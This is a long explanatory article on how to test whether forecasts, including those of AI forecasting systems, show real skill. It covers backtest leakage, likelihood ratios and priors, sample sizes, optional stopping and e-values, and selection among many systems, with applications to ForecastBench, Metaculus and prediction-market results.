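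The check covers only what the model writes down, though. Li and colleagues found that a forecast can benefit from knowledge the model was not supposed to use even when its written reasoning shows no sign of it. If a system gives only the message "Do not run machine 7 this week", there is no reasoning to check.

### Would the warning still have been news?

The test that Kamran and colleagues used on the sepsis model works for any system, whether or not it gives reasons for its warnings. The tester finds when people first suspected the harm, gives the system only the inputs from before then, and checks whether its success rate stays above the base rate. In a backtest, the cutoff is the date of the forecast.

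Suppose the factory's technicians had written worried notes about a machine in 40 of the 1,000 machine-weeks, and 16 of those machines failed. Six of the system's 20 warnings came after such a note, and four of those six were hits.

| | Warnings | Hits | Success rate | Base rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After a technician's note | 6 | 4 | 67% | 40% |
| No note beforehand | 14 | 2 | 14% | 3.5% |

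Luck alone would give the 14 warnings without a note half a hit on average, and two or more hits about 9 percent of the time. Two hits in 14 is therefore much weaker evidence than six in 20, which luck would produce about once in 3,000 tries. The system may still be useful for sorting through the technicians' notes, but six warnings, four of them hits, are too few to tell.

Throwing out every warning that followed a note can underrate the system, because it might have found the same fault from vibration data alone. If the vendor can rerun the same version on the same data with the notes removed, the manager can see which warnings remain. The rerun also has to leave out less obvious signs that someone suspected a fault, such as an order for a spare bearing or an extra inspection.

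It isn't always clear when suspicion began. A doctor may be worried for an hour before ordering anything, in which case a cut-off at the first order comes too late and makes the system look better than it is. A cut-off can also be too strict if the order was routine. Among the Michigan sepsis cases with any sign of treatment, a lactate test was the first sign in 47 percent, but 38 percent of lactate orders came from standard bundles, so some may not reflect suspicion. Kamran and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.53 with a cut-off at the first blood culture and 0.61 with a cut-off at the first fluids. Reporting several cut-offs like this shows readers how much the result depends on the choice.

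### What past data can still do

Leaks usually improve a system's score, so a poor result in a leaky test is more informative than a good one. If a model can't beat a simple rule on events that its training text may have described, there is little point in running a year-long live trial. Old records are also the right place to work out base rates, choose a baseline rule and try out a matching rule before the real test begins.

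Past events can provide a fair test of a language model if they happened after its release and any search is confined to an archive from before the forecast date. The developer's stated end date for the training data is a less safe cutoff, because the data may include later material. Paleka and colleagues asked a version of GPT-4o with a stated end date of October 2023 when President Biden had met Xi Jinping that year, and it replied that there was no record of a meeting. When they told it that its knowledge ran to November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. It may have guessed, since newspapers in October had discussed a possible visit. Paleka and colleagues still recommend leaving a gap of a few months after the stated end date or using the release date instead.

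Ye and colleagues designed their test so they can rerun it as new markets close. A model released in June could be tested on questions that closed in September, with its search cut off in August and the results ready in October. This works only if the archive keeps growing, because one that stops in January contains nothing about summer events.

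## How many correct warnings are enough?

Suppose the factory ran a clean test, with a matching rule written in advance and no technicians' notes among the inputs, and the result was still six hits in 20 warnings. A guesser working at the 5 percent base rate would get at least six hits in about one of every 3,000 such tests. To judge whether this system is guessing, the manager also has to know how often a system with skill would produce the same record.

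Wagenmakers, Wetzels and colleagues illustrate this with a lottery in *Why Psychologists Must Change the Way They Analyze Their Data*. An honest ticket holder is very unlikely to win, but a win isn't evidence of cheating, because it is even less likely that someone learned the winning number in advance.

### What each warning adds

Say the vendor claimed before the trial that 30 percent of the system's warnings would come true. If the claim is right, each warning has a 30 percent chance of being a hit, and if the system is guessing, a 5 percent chance. Dividing one probability by the other shows how far each result favours the claim:

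hit: 0.30 / 0.05 = 6

false alarm: 0.70 / 0.95 = 0.74

So a hit multiplies the evidence for skill by 6, and a false alarm cuts it by about a quarter. If the warnings are independent, the results multiply:

6⁶ × 0.737¹⁴ ≈ 650

This number is the *likelihood ratio*: the record is about 650 times more probable if the vendor's claim is true than if the system is guessing. Counting only the hits gives the same ratio, because a system with a 30 percent hit rate gets exactly six hits in 20 about 19 percent of the time, and a guesser does so about 0.03 percent of the time.

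If all 20 warnings followed minor faults, the fair comparison is a guesser with a 20 percent chance of a hit. Each hit then multiplies the evidence by only 1.5 and each false alarm by 0.875, so the whole record gives a ratio of 1.8, which is hardly any evidence.

The ratio also depends on what the vendor claimed.

| Claimed success rate | Likelihood ratio against a 5% guesser |
| --- | --- |
| 15% | 150 |
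| 30% | 650 |
| 50% | 125 |
| 90% | 0.0000007 |

This record would be strong evidence against a vendor's promise of a 90 percent success rate, because a guesser is over a million times more likely than a 90 percent system to produce it. The ratio peaks at 30 percent because that is the success rate the system had. A manager who sees six hits in 20 and only then decides that "skill" means 30 percent has therefore picked the comparison that most favors the system. If nobody made a claim beforehand, the manager could give every success rate from 0 to 100 percent equal weight. Each number of hits from 0 to 20 would then have a 1 in 21 chance, and the ratio would be about 160.

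### What the manager believed beforehand

A ratio of 650 doesn't mean that the odds are 650 to 1 in favour of skill. Held, Matthews and colleagues (2021), in *Reverse-Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis*, give the rule in its compact form:

odds after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds before the evidence

If the manager thought beforehand that 1 in 1,000 such systems has skill, the odds of skill were 1 to 999. Multiplying those odds by 650 gives 0.65 to 1, or a 39 percent chance of skill, so luck is still the more likely explanation.

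| Chance of skill before the trial | After a ratio of 650 | After a ratio of 1.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10 | 99% | 16% |
| 1 in 100 | 87% | 1.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 39% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.06% | 0.0002% |

People argue mainly about the starting figure, or *prior*. After the psychologist Daryl Bem reported experiments in which people seemed to sense future events, Wagenmakers and colleagues argued for a very low prior for precognition, because nobody knows of a mechanism by which the future could affect the brain and because casinos still make money. In one of Bem's experiments, people guessed right 53.1 percent of the time. A gambler who could do that at roulette, starting with 100 euros and betting 10 at a time on red or black, would have a 48.6 percent chance of reaching a million euros before going broke.

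For illustration, Wagenmakers and colleagues set the prior probability at 10⁻²⁰. A flawless experiment with a likelihood ratio of 19, which they describe as strong evidence, would raise that probability only to 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁹.

People who can't settle on a prior can work backwards from the number of correct predictions that would convince them. Held and colleagues describe a calculation that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1950. A person who claims extrasensory perception guesses random digits from 0 to 9, and each correct guess multiplies the odds that the ability is real by 10. Good asked how many correct guesses in a row a sceptic would need before thinking the ability more likely real than not. Needing 20 implies a prior of about 10⁻²⁰, and needing three implies a prior of about 1 in 1,000.

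In the factory, a ratio of 650 makes skill more likely than not for anyone whose prior was above about 1 in 650. So the manager can ask whether more than 1 in 650 products of this kind work. Independent tests of similar products are the best guide. Without those, the manager can check whether the system receives any information that could reveal a coming failure. Vibration sensors plausibly provide such information, so for a system that reads them, a prior of 1 in 1,000 seems too low and 1 in 10 may be closer. The prior should be much lower for a chatbot that names the date of a global blackout without data from any power grid.

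The manager should write down the prior before opening the file, because it is easy to believe afterwards that one had always expected the system to work. Reporting the likelihood ratio separately lets readers who disagree with the prior multiply the ratio by their own prior odds.

### How many warnings to plan for

Before a trial starts, the manager can work out how likely the trial is to detect a system that works. The usual method is to set a pass mark that a guesser would reach less than 5 percent of the time. If a guesser is right on 5 percent of warnings, the pass mark for 20 warnings is four hits, which the guesser reaches 1.6 percent of the time. Three hits would be too lenient, because the guesser gets at least that many 7.5 percent of the time. A system with a 30 percent success rate gets four or more hits 89 percent of the time, so a trial of 20 warnings is long enough for this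 comparison.

It is much too short for comparing the system with the guesser who picks from recent faults. Against a 20 percent chance of a hit, the pass mark in 20 warnings is eight, and a genuine 30 percent system reaches it only 23 percent of the time. More than three times in four, the trial would fail a system that was better than the rule. An approximate formula gives the number of warnings needed for a 90 percent chance of passing such a system:

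warnings needed ≈ ((1.645 × √(0.2 × 0.8) + 1.282 × √(0.3 × 0.7)) / (0.3 − 0.2))² ≈ 155

The 1.645 comes from the 5 percent limit on the chance of passing a guesser, and the 1.282 comes from the 90 percent chance of passing a good system. With 155 warnings, the pass mark is 40 hits. A guesser would average 31 hits and a good system 46 or 47. At 20 warnings a year, collecting 155 takes nearly eight years.

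This formula squares the gap between the two success rates, so confirming a small improvement takes many warnings. If the system's true success rate were 25 percent instead of 30, the trial would need about 590 warnings.

### When the harm is too rare to wait for

A single hit on a rare harm can be strong evidence. If the harm follows 1 in 1,000 random warnings and 1 in 10 of the system's, one hit multiplies the odds that the system is predicting rather than guessing by 100. But a hit may not come for decades. If the factory has a certain kind of explosion once every 50 years, a system that predicts half of them will average one hit a century.

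Earthquake forecasters can be short of data even when they study a whole country. *Comment on "Assessing CN earthquake predictions in Italy"* (2017) calls the very limited data a serious obstacle to testing CN, an earthquake alarm method, on Italy alone.

Pooling sites is the obvious way to get more data. Eight factories that each receive 20 warnings a year would supply the 155 warnings within a year. Each factory needs its own baseline, because otherwise the system could look skilful just by sending most of its warnings to the factory whose machines fail most often. If all eight factories bought the same faulty batch of brakes, eight correct warnings about them might be little more evidence than one. A pooled result can also hide that the system is useless in one factory if it works in the other seven.

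Testers can also score warnings of milder harms, such as jams, which happen often enough for testers to judge those warnings within months. A good record on jams should make the manager more confident in the AI's warnings of dangerous failures, but it can't replace evidence on those warnings, because jams may have different causes.

If the system can answer questions, the manager can get more forecasts, for example by asking it every Monday which machine is most likely to fail. That would give 50 warnings a year instead of 20, but their success rate would probably be lower because some would come in weeks when the system detected nothing worrying. Each daily forecast would add less evidence than a weekly one, because the factory would still have only 50 dangerous failures a year and Tuesday's forecast for machine 7 would mostly repeat Monday's.

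### Stopping at a good moment

Few people wait eight years before checking the results. Suppose an outside tester keeps the record, checks it after every warning, and announces success as soon as it passes the 5 percent test. Two hits in the first seven warnings would pass, and so would three in the first 16. Checking this often gives a guesser more chances to pass, because a guesser's record rises and falls by luck and the tester can stop when it is high. A guesser has a 1.6 percent chance of passing if the tester checks only after the 20th warning, but a 7 percent chance if the tester checks after each of the 20.

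A false success becomes more likely the more often the tester checks the results. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) simulated 20,000 trials of a reading app that had no effect. Stopping at the first result that passed the 5 percent test produced a false success in 19.5 percent of trials after ten looks and in 37.6 percent after 100. In simulations for *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022), testing after every new pair of observations gave 64 false positives in 100 runs with one standard test and 57 with another. If the tester can keep checking indefinitely, a false success is practically guaranteed, as both *Always Valid Inference* (2015) and *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) explain.

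Statisticians have known about this problem since at least 1940, when William Feller noticed it in research on extrasensory perception. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) recounts that history and cites a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in which 56 percent admitted deciding whether to collect more data after checking if their results were significant. People who do this needn't be dishonest. The psychologist Dana Carney led a famous study on the benefits of "power posing" and later disavowed its conclusion. Carney recalled testing about 25 people, checking the effect, and then adding 10, 7 and 5 more, which "seemed like saving money" at the time.

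Waiting until the end to look at the results can also mislead. Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, imagine a weather forecaster who plans to check a new model after a year but notices a strong bias after six months. An ordinary test is then no longer valid, because the observed bias prompted it. But if the forecaster waits and the bias reverses in the second half of the year, the two errors may cancel out and make the model look fine.

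### A bet against luck

*E-values* let a tester look as often as they like. The tester imagines a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets against the hypothesis that the system is guessing. Before each outcome is known, the gambler stakes everything on terms that would be fair if the hypothesis were true. For the factory, those terms can be the numbers from the likelihood ratio, so that a hit multiplies the gambler's money by 6 and a false alarm multiplies it by 0.737. If the system is guessing, the average result is

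0.05 × 6 + 0.95 × 0.737 = 1

so the gambler neither gains nor loses on average. If the system really has a 30 percent success rate, each bet multiplies the money by 2.3 on average.

The tester declares success when the money reaches 20 units. If the system is guessing, the chance that this ever happens is at most 5 percent, however long the trial lasts. If the chance were higher, a gambler who always quit at 20 would end up with more than 1 unit on average, which is impossible in a fair game. Raising the threshold to 100 lowers the maximum error rate to 1 percent.

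The factory's money might have grown as follows, if the hits were warnings 3, 5, 9, 12, 15 and 19.

| After warning | Hits so far | Gambler's money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 1 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 2 | 14 |
| 8 | 2 | 5.8 |
| 9 | 3 | 35 |
| 12 | 4 | 113 |
| 15 | 5 | 367 |
| 19 | 6 | 881 |
| 20 | 6 | 649 |

The tester could have stopped at the ninth warning or carried on. The final figure is again the likelihood ratio of 650. Ramdas and colleagues show that when one definite claim is tested against one definite rival, the likelihood ratio is the bet that makes money grow fastest if the claim is true. Abraham Wald built a test on the same running product in the 1940s, but his test stops as soon as the product crosses a preset upper or lower limit. Arnold and colleagues think such rigid stopping rules are unsuitable for forecasts that people want to keep monitoring.

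*The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (2019) suggests that multiplying the money bet by 5 might merit attention, and that multiplying it by 100 or 1,000 might be conclusive. The paper recommends describing evidence as winnings partly because everyone knows a gambler can win by luck, but people tend to forget about luck when they read a small probability.

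The gambler can change the terms from one warning to the next, as long as they are fair and the bet comes before the outcome. The bets can therefore use a better baseline than the average base rate. A hit on a machine without a recent fault, where a guesser would have a 3.3 percent chance, multiplies the money by 9. A hit just after a minor fault multiplies it by only 1.5. Earthquake researchers have proposed *gambling scores* on a similar principle, in which a successful alarm counts for more if the earthquake was less likely (*Gambling scores in earthquake prediction analysis*, 2010). But one version, in which forecasters share a common pool of bets, loses almost all the information about which earthquakes they predicted, according to the comment on the Italian alarms.

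Real skill can take longer to detect with a test that allows checking at any time. Against a guesser that is right 20 percent of the time, a system that is right 30 percent of the time has roughly an 80 percent chance of reaching 20 units within 155 warnings, compared with a 90 percent chance of passing a single test at the end. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* found a larger gap in simulations of an effective reading app. By 200 pupils per group, the e-value had detected the effect in 21 percent of trials, while a test planned for that number would have detected it in 52 percent. By 1,000 per group, the e-value had detected it in 92 percent.

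### Inflation forecasts that failed in 2022

Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026), in *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, used this kind of bet to check nine forecasting models. Each model assigned probabilities across a range of possible inflation rates, and the gambler bet against the hypothesis that those probabilities were right. The gambler learned from earlier months how the forecasts tended to go wrong and bet that they would go wrong the same way again.

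One of the models forecast euro area inflation a month ahead, using about 20 economic series. An ordinary test on the whole period, from late 2010 to April 2025, found no problem, with a p-value of 0.815. The gambler's money also stayed near 1 for most of that time, but it began to rise sharply in late 2022 and eventually reached about 10 million. During the surge in prices, actual inflation repeatedly fell at the far ends of the model's forecast range, which means the range was much too narrow. The ordinary test missed this because the long quiet period masked it.

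The bet doesn't always detect faults better than the ordinary test. For another model of euro-area inflation, the ordinary test found a clear fault (a p-value of 0.004), while the gambler's money stayed below 1 most of the time. The money grows only if the bet matches the fault. A similar model for the United States gave ranges that were too wide in the 1990s, and the gambler won about 10,000 by betting that they were. When the ranges became too narrow in the early 2000s, the gambler was still betting that they were too wide and lost money, although the forecasts were no better.

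The result also depends on what the gambler knows. In *Bet on Features*, Antonov, Pibernik and colleagues (2026) ran such bets against Chronos-2, an AI forecasting model, on sales at 1,115 shops. Gamblers who knew when a shop was running a promotion exposed the model's errors far more often than gamblers who knew only its past record. So at the factory, a gambler whose money stays near 1 has not proved that the system is guessing. The system may have skill only on the old presses, and a bet on all its warnings averages those with the rest.

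Simple multiplication also works only if each bet is settled before the gambler makes the next. If the system sent a warning every Monday about the following four weeks, four bets would be open at once. Grob and colleagues split overlapping forecasts into separate chains, each with its own gambler, and raise the threshold. With four chains, the average of the gamblers' highest winnings would have to reach about 75 instead of 20.

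### Stopping machine 7 while doubting the system

The manager may have to decide about the next warning long before any of these tests gives an answer. Suppose stopping a machine for a week costs $20,000 and prevents a dangerous failure that would cost $200,000. If the chance of failure is 10 percent, running the machine costs $20,000 on average, the same as stopping it. Above 10 percent it is cheaper to stop. In general, it pays to act when

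probability of harm > cost of acting / loss prevented

Meteorologists call this the cost-loss rule. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on an AI weather model, cites work from 1952 and 1977 for the rule and says that ratios of about 0.01 to 0.2 are typical for severe weather. People with different costs can therefore reasonably respond to the same forecast in different ways. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) explains that if the chance of rain is 10 percent, only people whose ratio is below 0.1 should take precautions.

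With a prior of 1 in 1,000, the manager now thinks there is a 39 percent chance that the system has skill, in which case its next warning has a 30 percent chance of coming true. Otherwise the chance is 5 percent:

0.39 × 30% + 0.61 × 5% ≈ 15%

Running the machine would cost about $30,000 on average and stopping it $20,000, so the manager should stop it, even though the system is probably just guessing. At these costs, a 20 percent chance that the system has skill is enough to make a warning worth acting on. But if the vendor had made no claim before the trial and the manager used the ratio of 160, the chance of skill would be 14 percent and the next warning would carry a risk of about 9 percent, so the manager should keep the machine running.

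The same costs can be applied to a whole year. *MW-Nowcast* (2026), a paper on rainfall forecasting, adds up the cost of every protective action and the loss from every event that nobody prepared for. If we assume that a stoppage always prevents the failure, the same method gives the following totals for the factory.

| Policy | Stoppages | Failures not prevented | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
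| Never stop a machine | 0 | 50 | $10.0 million |
| Obey the AI system | 20 | 44 | $9.2 million |
| Stop after every minor fault | 100 | 30 | $8.0 million |
| Stop every machine every week | 1,000 | 0 | $20.0 million |

Acting on the system's warnings would have saved $800,000 in the year of the trial. But if its six hits were luck, we should expect one hit next year, and acting on the warnings would then cost $200,000 more than ignoring them.

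The rule based on minor faults saves more, because it prevents 20 failures instead of six. A machine that has just had a minor fault has a 20 percent chance of failing dangerously, which is above the 10 percent threshold, so the manager should stop it whether or not the AI system sends a warning. If all the system's warnings follow minor faults, they save this factory nothing extra, even if 30 percent of them are correct, as the vendor claims. They would be useful if stopping a machine cost $50,000, because the threshold would then be 25 percent, above the rule's 20 percent success rate but below the system's 30 percent.

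## What if this system was picked out of many?

A guesser would get six or more hits in 20 warnings only about once in 3,000 trials. But suppose vendors install 1,000 worthless systems in 1,000 factories like this one, and each system sends 20 warnings. The chance that none of them gets six or more hits is 0.99967 raised to the power of 1,000, or about 72 percent. That leaves a 28 percent chance that at least one does, and the manager is likely to hear about that one.

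| Systems without skill | Chance that the best has five or more hits | Chance that the best has six or more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| 20 | 5% | 0.7% |
| 100 | 23% | 3% |
| 500 | 72% | 15% |
| 1,000 | 92% | 28% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 96% |

A manager who chose the system because of its record needs to know how often the best of all the candidate systems would get six hits by guessing. The chance that a single guesser gets six hits applies if the manager chose the system before the trial.

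The record is still some evidence of skill. Suppose one of the 1,000 systems is skilled enough that 30 percent of its warnings come true. It has a 58 percent chance of six or more hits, while the 999 guessers together produce 0.33 such records on average. A system with six or more hits is then more likely to be the skilled one than a guesser. But a manager who thought that one system in ten worked should doubt that estimate on learning that the vendor tried 1,000 and the best had six hits. If 100 of them had a 30 percent success rate, at least one would almost certainly have had ten or more hits.

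### A tipster who is never wrong

Virus Bulletin's *Predictions about the prediction scam* (2008) describes how a swindler can exploit this. The swindler writes to 32 people about a match with two possible results, predicting one result to half of them and the opposite to the rest. The swindler then drops the 16 who got the wrong prediction, splits the other 16 the same way for a second match, and does the same with the remaining eight for a third. Four people have then seen three predictions, all correct, and the swindler offers to sell them the next.

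The tipster sent 56 predictions and 28 were right, which is what tossing a coin would give on average. The four customers can't discover this by checking their own letters, because every letter is genuine and arrived before the match. They would have to find some of the other 28 people.

The same thing can happen without a swindler. If 1,000 honest vendors each keep a proper forecast log and newspapers write only about the one with the best record, readers are in the same position as the tipster's four customers.

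### Counting every system

The obvious remedy is to count every system that anyone tried, including versions the vendor dropped and settings it discarded. If the vendor won't give a number, the manager can work out how many systems would make luck a plausible explanation. With more than about 155 systems that only guess, the chance that at least one gets six hits rises above 5 percent. The manager can then ask whether 155 similar trials are likely to have taken place.

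A tester who knows how many systems were tried can apply the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the usual 5 percent limit by that number. For ten systems the limit is 0.5 percent, so a system needs five hits to pass instead of four. For 1,000 systems the limit is 0.005 percent and the pass mark is seven, so the factory's six hits would fail. The correction keeps the chance of passing even one guesser below 5 percent, but it also rejects many good systems. A system with a 30 percent success rate gets four or more hits 89 percent of the time, but seven or more only 39 percent.

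A more lenient method controls the *false discovery rate*, the average share of guessers among the systems that pass. The tester ranks the systems by p-value, the chance that a guesser would do at least as well. With ten systems, the limit is 0.5 percent for the best, 1 percent for the second, 1.5 percent for the third and so on. The tester finds the lowest-ranked system that meets its own limit, then passes that system and all those above it. If the tests are independent, guessers will make up at most 5 percent of the passes on average.

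Suppose the ten systems got 6, 5, 4, 4, 2, 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0 hits.

| System | Hits in 20 | p-value | Bonferroni limit | False discovery limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 6 | 0.03% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| B | 5 | 0.26% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| C | 4 | 1.6% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| D | 4 | 1.6% | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| E | 2 | 26% | 0.5% | 2.5% |

Bonferroni passes only A and B. The false discovery method passes A, B, C and D. C passes because it ranks above D, which meets its limit. Bonferroni makes more sense for a manager about to rely on a single system. The false discovery method suits someone drawing up a shortlist for further tests, where including an occasional lucky system does little harm.

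Those further tests are the best remedy. If the winner issues 20 new warnings next year, the tester is checking one system chosen in advance, so the ordinary pass mark of four hits applies however many systems it was picked from. Even a good system will usually do worse the second time. If ten systems all have a 30 percent success rate, each will average six hits out of 20, but the best of them will have about nine the first year and average six the next.

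### Level with the superforecasters

Hundreds of AI systems now compete to forecast world events, and the news is mostly about the winners. ForecastBench, a running test by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares such systems with *superforecasters*, people with exceptional forecasting records. Half its questions are *dataset questions*, which a program generates from series such as share prices, and half are *market questions*, which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Epoch AI explains that every question is about an event that hasn't happened yet, and that scores run from 0 to 100, with an uninformed guess scoring 50.

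The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The p-values, which assume equal accuracy, were 0.41 for the top system (from Cassi AI), 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind, none of them close to 0.05. That alone doesn't prove equality, since a short enough test would also find no clear difference between a superforecaster and a beginner.

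The Institute itself cautioned that it had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable with time. It added that the ranking may shift as more questions resolve, and that the uncertainty ranges overlap so much that the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) puts more weight on the first caveat, which Hatch also raised. It adds that the people who made the July 2024 forecasts worked largely alone and barely updated them, although research has found that teams of forecasters do better than individuals. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has a commercial interest in this argument, but the facts about the human scores are not in dispute.

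As Hatch pointed out, the superforecasters and the AI systems also answered different questions. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis from August, Dominus (2026) counts 57 resolved market questions for the 39 superforecasters, all from one round, and up to 3,076 for the AI systems. The two sets don't overlap. ForecastBench makes the scores comparable by subtracting the market's own error on each question. Dominus checked whether the humans had benefited from an easier mix of questions and found almost no effect.

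### Could anyone beat the price?

Because of that subtraction, a market score measures how much a forecaster improved on the market price. Dominus tested 527 entries for such improvement and, with the false discovery rate held at 5 percent, found that 442 were significantly less accurate than the price and none was significantly more accurate.

The price is the right baseline because the forecasters already had it. Each market question came with the price from ten days before the forecasts were due, and anyone could have submitted that number unchanged. Without the price, ForecastBench's own basic models scored 51.5, barely better than always answering "50 percent". With it they scored 68.1, so nearly all their apparent ability came from the price. Copying the price would have scored 70.9, so the models' changes to it made their forecasts slightly worse.

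The figure of 442 is slightly unfair to the entries, because Dominus's main test used the price on the day the forecasts were due, which was ten days newer than the price in the question. Of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard, 204 did no better than copying the older price.

Two entries beat the price before correction: a Cassi system, with a p-value of 0.004, and the median superforecaster forecast, with 0.017. Luck could easily produce two such results. Even without correction, 437 entries were clearly worse than the price, which leaves 90 that might be just as good. If all 90 were exactly as good as the price, each would have a 2.5 percent chance of seeming clearly better, so about two would.

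But the Institute and Good Judgment had already been arguing about these two entries in July, and Dominus did not find them by searching through 527 entries. Testing only two entries named beforehand means running two tests, so the Bonferroni limit is 2.5 percent for each, and both meet it.

This defence works better for the superforecasters than for Cassi. The Institute included the superforecasters as its human benchmark in 2024, before it had any scores to choose by. It named Cassi in July because Cassi was leading the table, and the August test probably reused most of the results behind that lead. A cleaner test of Cassi would use only questions asked after the July announcement.

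An AI system that fails to beat the market price isn't necessarily worse than top humans, because the price combines many people's forecasts and the superforecasters only narrowly beat it. Some AI systems may also mostly repeat the price. Good Judgment notes that one model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. Repeating the price may hardly hurt a system's score, but it is a serious flaw if the system is meant to warn of things nobody else expects.

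The Institute promised a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which would replace the two-year-old scores. Searches in early December found no results from it.

### Ten bots against ten professionals

AI forecasters now match or beat top humans on standard questions, which ask about a definite event or number within the next few months. The best evidence that they match top humans comes from Metaculus, because Metaculus picked the best bots on one set of questions and tested them on another.

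In spring 2026, Metaculus had 173 bots forecast on 297 questions, and ten professional forecasters answered 99 of them. Metaculus chose the ten bots that had done best on the questions the professionals weren't asked, then compared the two teams on the shared 99. It hid the professionals' forecasts so that the bots couldn't copy them.

The professionals won by 1.25 points a question, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.37 points behind to 4.87 ahead. In the second quarter of 2025 they had won by 20 points. The spring test was therefore long enough to rule out a gap near that size, which makes it better evidence of near-equality than a high p-value alone.

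The summer result was closer still, with the professionals ahead by 0.26 points a question and a p-value of 0.935 (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Four of the ten professionals finished above every bot, compared with nine in spring. Metaculus cautions against relying on such individual rankings, because the more individuals it compares, the more likely it is that one is ranked wrongly by luck.

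The evidence that AI sometimes beats top humans is less clear. On ForecastBench's dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters in July's early results. These questions suit AI systems, which can look up a lot of data and calculate base rates quickly. An AI system also won the Metaculus Cup in September.

Astral Codex Ten, a blog that covers forecasting, concluded in November that AI forecasters equal or beat top humans on traditional questions. The conclusion was less certain for conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the stock market, and for forecasts about AI itself. Earlier in the year, top human and AI forecasters had given AI a 5 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026, and AI then solved one. A good record on standard questions is therefore a reason for the factory manager to take an AI system seriously, but the system's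 warnings about machines still need to be tested separately.

### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is an open seasonal contest in which people and AI systems answer the same live questions. Hindustan Times reported that an AI system won it for the first time on 5 September 2026, and that other AI systems came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang, a Texan who works alone, built the winning bot in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. It finished ahead of four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

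The size of the field depends on which entrants are counted. Hundreds of people and bots entered the summer Cup. Metaculus' *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports 1,130 entrants for the spring Cup, but only 54 of them answered more than three-quarters of the questions. Someone who answers three questions has little chance of winning, so perhaps 50 entrants, rather than 1,000, could realistically have won by luck.

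The Cup has about fifty questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, written in July, which is a small number for telling the best entrant from the tenth best. Midway through the summer contest, two humans and two AI systems from the spring top ten were in the top ten again, while another leading bot had fallen to about 40th. If the ranking were pure luck among 54 serious entrants, about two of the ten would return on average, and four or more would return about 7 percent of the time. With 1,130 equal entrants, even one returning would be surprising.

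Liang's bot has not had time to repeat its win. The next Cup, which Metaculus (2026) lists as starting on 28 August, ends on 1 January 2027. In September the bot was leading a separate contest for AI systems, which is a good sign, but that contest had not finished. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen compared recent tournament results to exhibition matches. Those results are stronger evidence about AI forecasters in general, since three finished in the top five, than evidence that Liang's is the best.

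### From $35 to $1.94 million

One of Preseen's developers had an AI system bet on Kalshi, a market where users trade on the outcomes of events. In seven months, the system turned $35 into $1.94 million, the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history.

The money grew about 55,000-fold. If Kalshi's prices were fair, no betting strategy could give an account more than a 1 in 55,000 chance of doing that, by the same rule that limits the gambler in an e-value test. But if a million people tried, luck could produce up to 18 such winners on average. The real number would be much lower, because few people bet boldly enough to have any real chance of a 55,000-fold gain. Kalshi doesn't disclose how many users it has, according to Mint's *Why almost everyone loses—except a few sharks—on prediction markets*.

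The number of separate bets matters even more. Someone who staked everything on each of 16 even-odds bets and won them all would turn $35 into $2.3 million, with a chance of 1 in 65,536. If the AI system made 5,000 such bets and never risked more than 1 percent of its money on each, luck would practically never multiply the money even a hundredfold. Neither news account gives the number of bets the system made. According to Astral Codex Ten, AI systems can bet on hundreds of markets a week. At that rate, the system would have made thousands of bets in seven months, and luck would be very hard to believe as an explanation.

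The size of a profit doesn't show this. Hindustan Times' *Kalshi trader ‘Kenobi’ makes nearly $2 million, scores $928K from Nvidia bet* (2026) describes a human trader, Edwin Dorsey, who made about as much on the same market, nearly half of it from one bet. Mint describes John Pederson, an out-of-work cook who turned $2,000 into $41,000, partly with a sports strategy developed with AI help, then lost it all on a single bet about what a celebrity would say.

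Preseen's developer has not repeated the gain and told Astral Codex Ten that it couldn't be done, because the AI system had already taken most of the easy money and similar systems were competing for the rest. That is reasonable, since another 55,000-fold gain would come to more than $100 billion. The developer could still test the system's skill by betting small fixed amounts from a stated date and publishing every result. Preseen's bots have also come second and fifth among the 173 bots in Metaculus's spring tournament, and one came third in the spring Cup. Those contests used different questions and scoring, so the results make luck a much less likely explanation for the Kalshi winnings.

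### Do winners keep winning?

Researchers have also tested for luck among a large number of accounts on Polymarket, another prediction market. The Jerusalem Post reports that they compared each account's profit with 10,000 simulations in which the outcomes were random. Only 12 percent of the biggest winners did better than this benchmark. About 60 percent of the apparently lucky winners lost money on a separate set of events.

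The accounts that did pass the test were more likely to do well again. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) reports that 44 percent of the accounts that looked skilled on one set of events also looked skilled on another, compared with about 10 percent of skilled mutual-fund managers in earlier studies. The researchers chose the second set at random instead of using later events, so the figure is better evidence that the skill extended to other questions than that it lasted.

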